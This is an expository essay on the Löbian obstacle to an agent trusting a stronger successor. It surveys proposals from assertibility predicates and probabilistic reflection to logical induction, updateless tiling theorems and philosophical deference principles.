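4. P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those that Y can notate, which is Y's level. X's level is therefore higher than Y's.

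An infinite line of such parents and children would require an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist. The theorem also covers an agent that rewrites itself, if it knows the new code and knows the new version will be truthful.

Alexander describes this as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. That seems too strong, because the ordinal measures very little of what people mean by intelligence. Alexander's agents only list facts, without acting or observing anything. The measure leaves out speed, planning, skill at experiments and all mathematical knowledge except which programs are notations. X can have a higher level than Y without knowing everything Y knows. Alexander accepts that Y might be faster and better at solving problems, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for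 the measure.

The claim that no infinite line exists does not depend on the name, but it allows lines of any finite length. An agent at level ω can have a child at level one billion, followed by a billion further generations. In practice, people rarely know that the systems they build are truthful, even when they have all the code. The theorem limits what a creator can know about its creations, so it does not apply to a creator that settles for less than knowledge.

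Alexander points out another way around the theorem, in which two agents each write half of a child's code and keep that half secret. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not limit the child's level by either parent's. But if a single earlier agent had created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still rank below that ancestor. It also seems odd for an agent to gain the right to create a better successor by knowing less about it.

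The two repairs do not conflict with the theorem. The agents in D₀, D₁ and so on are not truthful, since they hold that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in K establishes only that its successor's theorems are true with κ − 1 in place of κ, not that they are true as they stand.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own proposal gives the agent a new concept, *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver adds a predicate A(φ), meaning "φ is assertible", to a theory, with axioms that include φ → A(φ) but not the reverse, A(φ) → φ. Accepting the reverse as a principle would mean endorsing every possible justification at once, including justifications that use that principle.

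The new theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof follows the usual argument for soundness, with "assertible" in place of "true". Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is A(φ) rather than φ. The theory can express the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" without contradiction, as long as it does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

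Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that A(φ) permits any act that φ permits. This gives the agent all four kinds of trust. If the agent proves that φ is provable, it can prove A(φ) and act. If it proves that each case of a general claim is provable, it can prove that each case is assertible, and an axiom then makes the general claim assertible. If it proves "φ, or φ is provable", it can derive A(φ) from either half.

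The new rule's safety depends on the original theory. Weaver proves that if this theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. But if the original theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It follows that every sentence is assertible, so the agent may do anything. The agent cannot use its theory to rule this out, so its designers have to know that the original theory is sound before they give it the rule.

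Successors that act for themselves remain a problem because the parent has to approve every decision a successor might make, not just accept a particular theorem from it. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. To cover independent successors, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly one greater than the next. The first agent needs a proof that its act makes "G is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, as in A(A(A(...))). The second needs only κ₂ layers, and the parent's trust in the second agent's proof supplies the missing layer.

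No infinite sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease like this. The axioms are consistent only because any single proof uses finitely many of them. Weaver admits the construction is nonstandard, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

### Keeping the belief outside the logic

Some people think the obstacle comes from a mistake about what trust requires. Any agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on their conclusions being true of the world, though it has never proved this. A chess program relies on its rules being right without proving that they are. On this view, the belief that T is sound belongs outside T, in how the agent connects its formulas to the things they describe. An agent with this belief should accept a proof in T from anyone, because it would accept the same proof from itself.

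Critics reply that the obstacle lies in approving decisions that the successor will base on proofs nobody has found yet, rather than in accepting a proof that the parent can inspect. The parent's belief in the soundness of T makes a difference only if it affects those approvals, and in that case the parent is in effect reasoning in T plus a reflection principle for T. It can then approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T plus that principle.

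Defenders can answer that the successor only needs to give the parent valid proofs in T, whatever else it believes. This would be a useful form of delegation, but it would make the successor an assistant.

Designers could go further and explicitly permit the agent to act on a proof in T and to build any successor that has this same rule. If T is sound, every act other than building a successor will be as safe as its proof implies, and the line of successors can continue indefinitely. The agent has no proof that the permission is a good idea. Its warrant for relying on the permission would have to be an entitlement or come from the designers' reasons for trusting T. The permission also fixes T forever, so it doesn't help the agent decide whether to adopt T′.

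I think the defenders are right that an agent doesn't have to prove its theory sound before using it, since otherwise no agent could ever begin. But an agent whose rule demands a proof for every act still faces the obstacle. The defenders' argument is a reason to give that agent a different rule, which the designer still has to specify.

### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem needs a few assumptions about provability, so it might not apply to a notion of knowledge or belief that fails one of them. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) drops the counterpart of P3, the principle that if T proves φ, then T proves that it proves φ. For knowledge, P3 becomes "if you know something, you know that you know it", which many philosophers already doubt. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this principle, and Ahrenbach shows that these logics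 lead to contradictions once agents can think about self-referential sentences.

Ahrenbach's replacement has separate operators for knowledge and belief. What an agent knows is true, and its beliefs are consistent. It never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it. Neither operator satisfies the counterpart of P3, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails.

However, an older paradox arises without P3. It concerns the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know the sentence, and the sentence is true. This proves the sentence, and Ahrenbach's logic has a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So the agent does know the sentence, which is a contradiction. The proposed logic of knowledge is therefore unsafe for agents that can form such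 sentences, and those are the agents it was meant for. The argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs may be false.

Even a successful logic of belief wouldn't help the proof-based agent. P3 is a theorem about proofs, so an agent that acts only on proofs in T can't choose to drop it.

### What proof checkers assume

Mathematicians rely on computer proof checkers for proofs they have not read. A checker examines each proof after someone has produced it, whereas the agent would have to approve in advance every proof that another system might find. Mathematicians also trust the checker's axioms, which can be strong.

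The proof checker Lean, for example, sorts mathematical objects into types, and the types into an endless series of larger and larger universes. Mario Carneiro's *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019) shows that this system is stronger than the set theory ZFC, because it can prove the consistency of ZFC with any particular finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean is itself consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals.

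Few theorems need all this strength, and accepting one does not always require trusting Lean completely. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that no whole number has a certain checkable property. To accept a Lean proof of it, an agent therefore needs to assume only that Lean is consistent and that the program checking the proof works correctly.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) built a reflection principle for a different family of checkers, which use higher-order logic (HOL), a logic weaker than ZFC. They distinguish "outer" HOL, in which a person works, from "inner" HOL, a formal description of the same logic inside outer HOL. They wanted a general way to pass from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ.

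Earlier work had shown that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones. Their program breaks an expression such as "the successor of x" into pieces, matches the inner meaning of each piece with a copy of the outer object, and proves that the whole expression matches too. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore holds in outer HOL.

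Outer HOL cannot prove that such a model exists. Fallenstein and Kumar have to assume a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets, and they try to make this equivalent to assuming an inaccessible cardinal. The Löbian obstacle recurs here in working software, because inner HOL lacks the assumption and can't repeat the argument for a further copy of HOL inside itself.

The method can be extended to verify a system that replaces itself several times by using an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and a technique called model polymorphism. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that one purpose of the project was to find engineering difficulties that theory alone would miss. The most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition apply to many types. The software could check only the reasoning that followed from the large cardinals, so its users still had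 to decide whether to assume them.

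## Degrees of confidence in a stronger theory

An agent that acts only on proofs has to treat a well-tested conjecture and a wild guess alike, since it has a proof of neither. Mathematicians have different degrees of confidence in unproved statements. A designer could build an agent that does the same, assigning a probability to every mathematical statement, including "T′ is consistent", and revising these probabilities as it thinks further. Such an agent might work out for itself the starting probability of 0.9 assumed in the example of the quiet decades, and it might also escape the Löbian obstacle.

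### Where Löb's proof breaks down

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong examined what becomes of Löb's theorem when probability takes the place of proof. Let □_a φ now mean "the agent's probability for φ is at least 1 − a", and suppose that the agent's theory T can describe these probabilities. The three facts behind Löb's theorem then take a new form, for any a, b and c above 0:

- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □_a φ.
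- **P2.** T proves □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b} ψ). The doubts add up.
- **P3.** T proves □_a φ → □_c □_{a+b} φ. The agent is almost sure how confident it is, but only to within a margin of b.

The margin can be as small as you like but never zero, which is enough to stop the proof. Suppose T proves that if the agent is at least 90% confident of φ, then φ. Let S be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if the agent is at least 95% confident of S, then φ".

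1. Assume that the agent is at least 95.1% confident of S.
2. By P3, it is almost sure that it is at least 95% confident of S.
3. By P2, it is at least 95% confident of φ, because φ follows from S and the statement in line 2.
4. That is more than 90%, so φ.

T has now proved that φ follows if the agent is at least 95.1% confident of S. To prove S, T would have to prove that φ follows even at 95% confidence. Löb's original proof has no such gap, so T can prove S and then φ. Here the gap can be made smaller than 0.1 percentage points but cannot be eliminated.

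Armstrong also gave a counterexample to Löb's theorem for probabilities, so no other proof of it could succeed. Suppose T proves that the agent's probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves that the agent is less than 50% confident that 0 = 1. A false statement implies anything, so T also proves "if the agent is at least 50% confident that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, T would prove 0 = 1. The agent can therefore show that it is not confident of a contradiction, whereas PA cannot prove its own consistency.

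The result removes the logical barrier, but it does not entitle the agent to treat everything it is 90% confident of as true, since about a tenth of such statements should be false. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later post, concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. It also notes a drawback. Some agents that reason by proof can use Löb's theorem to establish that they will cooperate with each other, but this argument does not carry over directly to the probabilistic setting.

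The post explores Payor's lemma as a possible substitute. By this lemma, if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. To prove it, note that φ implies □φ → φ, so □φ implies □(□φ → φ), which implies φ by assumption. T therefore proves □φ → φ, so by P1 it proves □(□φ → φ), and φ follows. The proof doesn't use P3, and it still works if □ means "the agent is at least 95% confident", provided that whenever T proves φ → ψ, it also proves that the agent is at least as confident of ψ as of φ.

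### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Armstrong was building on a proposal that Paul Christiano had brought to a MIRI workshop shortly before and developed there with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, sets out the scheme. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent actually gives φ, and let Q be the symbol for P in the agent's own language. For all numbers a and b:

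**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Q(φ) < b) = 1.**

So if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent is certain that it does. It follows that the agent gives no credence to clearly false claims about its own probabilities:

**If P(a ≤ Q(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.**

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, because an agent can describe its own probabilities almost exactly in its own language.

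Yudkowsky tests the scheme on the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the agent gave it 29%, the agent would be certain that its probability was below 30%, and therefore certain that the sentence was true, which contradicts the 29%. If it gave the sentence 31%, it would be certain that the sentence was false, which contradicts the 31%. That leaves exactly 30%. The agent is then certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it can't tell on which side of 30% the probability falls. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below.

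This explains why the scheme needs strict inequalities. If it also held for "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", an agent that gave the sentence a probability of exactly 30% would be certain that the probability was exactly 30%, and therefore certain that the sentence was false. For the same reason, the agent can be certain that its probability is within ε of 30% for each particular ε above 0, but not that this holds for every ε at once. Similarly, an agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic can prove that each particular Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but not that they all do.

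The proof that such a P exists uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each coherent assignment of probabilities is mapped to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the required statements about it. The theorem implies that some assignment belongs to its own set. The proof gives no way to compute that assignment, so no machine could use it as it stands. Yudkowsky therefore held that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone produced a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it.

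Commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found that accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities do not guarantee good decisions. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "Q(G) < 0.1", where Q(G) is the probability the agent gives G, and that this probability is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B always pays 5. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the paper's scheme does not constrain what it expects to happen if it chooses A. The agent may think that G would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A look worse than B. It then chooses B, which confirms its certainty.

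### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements. A machine could run it, though far too slowly for practical use. The paper starts from a problem with standard probability theory, which requires that B be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that fact, as it implies every mathematical theorem. A perfectly rational agent would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it had never calculated the digit.

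Their alternative compares the agent to a market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that day. A slow process proves more and more theorems of T. The traders are computer programs whose daily running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses are possible if they result from truth values that the theorems proved so far do not rule out.

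For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader can buy a share each day, and once a proof appears, every share is worth $1. The trader's profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, though it risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. An agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that many other features of good reasoning follow from this criterion.

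The algorithm for constructing a logical inductor combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which comes to less than $1 in total. Such prices exist because a trader's orders may not jump when a price changes slightly. Without that rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price. Under the rule, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents over time.

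### Trusting a theory up to a horizon

A logical inductor can recognise a pattern of theorems long before it sees the proofs. If a fast program generates an endless sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … of theorems of T, the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit by buying one of the statements when its price was low and holding it until its proof appeared.

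The theorems about consistency follow from this. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let T′ be any consistent theory.

**On day n, the agent's probability for "no proof of a contradiction in T′ has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases.**

Each of these statements is true and can be proved in T by checking all the proofs of that length. The check may be long, but it requires no strong axioms, so T′ can be T itself or a much stronger theory. A logical inductor that starts from PA will come to trust ZFC in this sense, if ZFC is consistent.

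*Logical Induction* concedes that these results are unimpressive on their own, since a program could achieve the same by presuming every theory consistent until it finds a contradiction. The paper therefore adds a theorem about inconsistent theories. If a fast program lists infinitely many of them, the probability the agent assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then. The theorem relies on a pattern across the list, so for a single inconsistent theory, such as Frege's, it guarantees only that the agent will eventually distrust it.

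For many plans, an agent only needs to trust its theory up to some time horizon. A logical inductor starting from the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) would become certain that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually finishes. But the theory also proves, for each specific number of steps, that the search doesn't finish by then, so the inductor would learn not to expect a result within f(n) steps, for any computable f. The false axiom would do much less harm if the inductor's plans had deadlines.

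### Why the confidence stops short of certainty

A logical inductor never becomes certain that no proof in T, of any length, leads to a contradiction. Its probability for each sentence converges to a value, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 if T neither proves nor refutes the sentence. The value can't be 0, because a trader with $1 to spend would then have unlimited possible gains. It would buy one share in the sentence when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting infinitely many shares for at most $1. Each share might still be worth $1, since T never refutes the sentence. A similar trader who sells shares keeps the price from approaching 1.

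If T is PA, both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) get a limiting probability above 0. For each number, the agent becomes certain that the number does not code a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that no number does, because PA cannot prove this. The limiting probability of Con(PA) need not be high. The general bounds on a sentence's limiting probability depend only on the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence, which has little to do with whether the sentence is true.

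The market criterion also does not favour Con(PA) over its negation. If the agent conditions all its probabilities on a sentence ψ, the result is a logical inductor for T plus ψ. This holds for ¬Con(PA) as well as Con(PA), so an agent that took ¬Con(PA), which is false, as a new axiom would still meet the criterion.

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent should approach certainty about a general statement as it sees more and more of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable process can even approximate beliefs that meet this requirement together with a weak form of coherence and the rule that one should not be certain of a statement without proof. They kept the other two requirements and gave up Gaifman's.

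### What the confidence rests on

*Logical Induction* compares a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy receiving formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often did not supply proofs. After Hardy has verified enough formulas, he begins to trust the ones he can't yet check. Similarly, if a stronger theory T′ produces a long series of claims that T can eventually prove, the agent learns to believe the next claim before T proves it.

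This is consequence-based evidence. The agent trusts T′ because of a record of correct answers, and may have no idea why T′ is reliable. That record covers only claims that T can settle, so it provides little evidence about projective determinacy. The theorems also guarantee only long-run behavior. If you replaced all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 with zeros, it would still be a logical inductor. So an agent that must decide today whether to adopt T′ has no guarantee that today's probability is good.

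A logical inductor trusts its own future judgement. Roughly, given that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, its present confidence in φ is at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold, so that the agent can still disagree with its future self about sentences like "my later probability for this is below 50%". This self-trust is a probabilistic counterpart of a reflection principle, and the agent has it without proving that T is sound. But it applies only to what the same agent will think after seeing more theorems of T, not to the conclusions of a separate successor.

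### Guessing before there is a record

Mathematicians often have good reason to expect a statement to be true before anyone has a proof or a record of similar cases. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether this kind of reasoning could be made as exact as proof. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and either accepts the proof or leaves the statement undecided. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a statement and a set of informal arguments, always return a best guess, and revise that guess when given a new argument.

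The main rule for these guesses is the presumption of independence: if you know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, you multiply them to estimate the probability of both. Twin primes, for example, are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so under the presumption there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, and applying the presumption again gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. The estimate can be refined using other facts. If x is an odd prime, for instance, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

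A logical inductor would not raise its probability the first time it saw this argument. It might learn to trust such arguments after many of them had led to good predictions. An estimator would accept the argument at once because of its structure.

But even an estimate of 1 can be badly wrong. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one number in each pair is even. The presumption fails less obviously for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. It predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million and gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but there are none. Any solution would generate infinitely many others, and every large one would come from a smaller one, so the possible solutions are far from independent. Once someone points this out, the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues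 stress that their probabilities measure only chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

### From every finite part to the whole of ZFC

The presumption of independence yields a quick argument that ZFC is almost surely consistent:

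1. List the axioms of ZFC, and let Fₙ be the theory with only the first n of them as axioms. For each n, ZFC proves that Fₙ is consistent, because it proves that all n axioms hold at some stage of the universe of sets.
2. The estimator respects proofs, so it gives each statement "Fₙ is consistent" a probability of 1.
3. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms. So ZFC is consistent if every Fₙ is.
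4. If we presume that the statements are independent, the probability that they are all true is 1 × 1 × 1 × ..., which is 1.

Christiano and colleagues describe a crude estimator that treats "every number has property φ" as a very long series of independent claims, and so gives almost every statement of this form a probability of 0. The argument would raise the estimate for one such statement, "no number codes a contradiction in ZFC", from 0 to 1.

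The third step is safe, since it is a simple theorem about proofs. The fourth wrongly treats the statements as independent, because if Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so is Fₙ. This error doesn't matter if every probability is exactly 1. But if the agent gave each statement a probability of 0.999, multiplying the first thousand probabilities would give 0.37, and multiplying all of them would give 0. Because each statement implies all the earlier ones, the agent should be about 99.9% confident that they are all true.

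Even this correction is not automatic. A logical inductor that starts from ZFC assigns each particular Fₙ a probability that approaches 1, but its probability for the consistency of ZFC approaches a lower value. In some consistent ways of filling in what ZFC leaves open, a contradiction appears only after infinitely many axioms, at a position that no ordinary number reaches. An agent could exclude these only if it already had a firm grasp of which numbers are ordinary, and the axioms do not supply that.

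The second step has the most serious problem, which also affected Artemov's account of self-verification. An inconsistent ZFC would also prove the consistency of each Fₙ, so these proofs are no evidence that ZFC is consistent, and an agent that started with 0.9 confidence should stay at 0.9. The same argument would give a probability of 1 to the consistency of Frege's system, which is inconsistent.

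An estimator that respected only proofs in PA would avoid this circularity, but it could not complete the second step. Some finite part of ZFC is strong enough to prove that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove that part consistent. PA can prove only that, for each n, ZFC proves that Fₙ is consistent. To conclude that every Fₙ is consistent, an agent needs uniform reflection for ZFC, or something close to it, and an agent that accepts this principle can derive the consistency of ZFC without estimating anything.

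## Deferring to the decisions of a more capable agent

An agent only has to decide whether to let a successor act, which it can do without settling whether the successor's theory is sound. Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of this kind of decision. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Overruling a single choice counts as a modification, because it replaces what the other agent would have done. Whether an agent trusts a successor therefore depends on which modifications are possible. It might leave the successor alone if it could only shut it down, but step in if it could correct one bad habit.

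The definition applies to people as well as machines. A person who trusts an AI system doesn't want to change it, and an AI system doesn't want to interfere when people it trusts switch it off.

Under the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do, and so cannot approve each act in advance. The agent reasons instead about how the successor chooses. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they could expect it to play well because they knew how it searched for moves. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent tries to reason like this using only proofs.

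### Choosing without updating

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

For example, suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they will give you $100, but only if you would have given them $10 had it landed heads. It lands heads, and they ask for the $10. Under the best-known decision theories, you should refuse, since paying now only loses you money. But before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no such reason to modify itself.

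In the later version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response for every situation. It is easy to prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects the results, because any plan that includes self-modification has the same results as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so no decision depends on trusting another. A realistic agent also can't work out its whole plan in advance.

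In the earlier version, the agent chooses one response at a time and is unsure what it will choose elsewhere, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and on the second it doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. An agent with this problem would benefit from modifying itself, so any theorem about the earlier version has to exclude such cases.

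### Why the agent leaves its later choice alone

The main theorem concerns this earlier version. Suppose the agent can act now and will respond to another situation later. (The mathematics does not mention time, but the argument is easier to follow this way.) One of its possible acts, m, modifies the agent so that its later response will be b. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying act changes only one response, and the response it forces is not another self-modification.
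- **Fairness.** The agent expects the same from m as from going through the outward motions of m, changing nothing, and then responding with b anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. Consider the best pair of responses, one for now and one for later. The agent expects at least as much from "later I will choose whatever belongs to the best pair" as from that pair itself.
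- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will later choose whatever looks best by itself, though it need not know what that is.

The proof compares m with the best act that modifies nothing:

1. By fairness, m is worth the same as going through its motions now and responding with b later.
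2. Those two responses form a pair, so m is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best act now followed by "whatever belongs to the best pair".
4. By coordination, that is worth the same as the best act now followed by "whatever looks best by itself".
5. The agent already knows that it will choose whatever looks best by itself, so this is simply the value of the best act now.

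So m is never better than the best act that modifies nothing. The proof satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent never works out what it will do later.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. Their theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so. The later self also has the same utility function and prior probabilities as the earlier one, so the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent that reasons in T should trust one that reasons in T′. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit can be relaxed a good deal but not removed for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time. Permanently adopting a new theory would be such a change.

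### Knowing the value of a choice in advance

The proof relies mostly on Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent will later choose between two responses that it values at 10 and 6, and it thinks its later calculation is equally likely to select either one. It then expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 from leaving the choice open, but 10 from forcing the first response now, so it would rather overrule its later self.

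The assumption excludes this case by requiring the agent to expect at least 10 from choosing later. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent need not know its future action but must value it as accurately as if it did. The assumption also comes close to the conclusion it is meant to support, since an agent that expects its later choices to be as good as the best it can now identify has little reason to distrust them.

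A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε, which is 2 in the example. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so a modification can seem better by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error shrinks towards zero. The paper treats errors in the assumptions about coordination and the decision procedure similarly.

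The paper still needs another assumption, that the agent's expectations about its later response don't depend on what it does now. Otherwise an act that looks better in every column of a table can turn out worse:

| | Later response 1 | Later response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Act B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Act A is better than act B whichever response follows. But suppose doing A is a sign that the agent will choose response 2, while doing B is a sign that it will choose response 1. The agent then expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it does B and misses the best pair, A with response 1.

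The agent can avoid this extra assumption by accepting a guarantee that covers only some ways of behaving, which may not include the best one. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every pair of responses forever, but less and less often. This second method is useless to an agent that decides only once, and reckless if a single bad response could do irreparable harm. Under both methods, the guarantee is about long-run averages.

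Demski has also tried to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate, an idea that came from Scott Garrabrant. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (abramdemski, 2025) reports that the first informal proof was wrong and that several later drafts were discarded.

### Trusting one's own future opinions

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking when to defer to someone's opinions. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that your present probability for a claim should be r, given that your future probability for it will be r. If you know that you will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow morning, you should be 80% confident now. Philosophers call this principle Reflection, though it concerns a person's opinions and not the theorems of a theory. Van Fraassen compared having an opinion to making a promise. It is odd to promise something while adding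 that you probably won't do it, and he thought it similarly odd to hold an opinion while expecting your later opinions to mislead you.

But people can have good reason to expect this. William Talbott gave an example in 1991. Suppose you had spaghetti for dinner tonight, and you eat it about one night in ten. In a year you will have forgotten tonight's dinner, so you will think there is a 10% chance that it was spaghetti. By van Fraassen's principle, you should be only 10% confident now, even though you have just eaten it. In the same year, David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. If you have just taken it, you can expect to become sure that you can fly, but that is no reason to believe it now.

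The natural reply is to apply the principle only to future opinions that the agent will reach by learning more and reasoning well. This deals with both examples, but the agent must then know which of its possible changes are of that kind. An agent about to adopt PA + ¬Con(PA) can foresee being certain that PA is inconsistent. So an agent trying to find out whether adopting T′ would be more like learning or more like taking the drug can't tell from the fact that it would later feel sure.

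### An expert that doubts itself

Principles like van Fraassen's have problems even when the other agent reasons well. *Deference Done Better*, by Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), concerns experts who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to follow. One of its numerical examples applies well to a successor.

Suppose a plan is either safe or dangerous, and you think each equally likely. A better-informed successor has studied the evidence. Its confidence that the plan is safe is 90% if the plan is safe, and only 20% if the plan is dangerous. You know all this, but not which opinion the successor has. The successor is also unsure of its own reliability. When it is 90% confident, it leaves a 10% chance that the plan is dangerous, which would mean that it has misjudged the evidence and should have been 20% confident.

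Under van Fraassen's principle, you would become 90% confident that the plan is safe on learning that the successor is 90% confident. But the successor is 90% confident only if the plan is safe, so you should be certain. More generally, an expert who doubts itself is unsure whether its own opinion is the expert one. When you suppose that it is, you assume something the expert is unsure of, so you can't simply copy its probabilities. Nobody can follow van Fraassen's principle for an expert who might doubt itself in this way.

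You could still reasonably let the successor decide. Suppose going ahead gains 10 if the plan is safe and loses some amount if it is dangerous, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The table shows what you can expect on average, depending on who decides:

| Loss if dangerous | You decide alone | The successor decides | You ask, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
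| 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle row, you would not go ahead on your own, because going ahead loses 5 on average. The successor goes ahead when it is 90% confident, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. It does nothing when it is 20% confident. So it goes ahead only if the plan is safe. In the other rows, it does what you would have done anyway. You therefore never lose by letting it decide, and sometimes you gain.

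Asking first is better still, because you will know for certain from either answer whether the plan is safe. The post *local trust* gives a less extreme example about a weather forecaster. When she is 75% confident of rain, you become only 70% confident, because she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would rather let her decide on any bet about rain than decide without hearing her forecast, but hearing the forecast and correcting it would be best. You might trust her about rain but ignore her views on share prices. An agent could likewise trust a successor about arithmetic but not about infinite sets.

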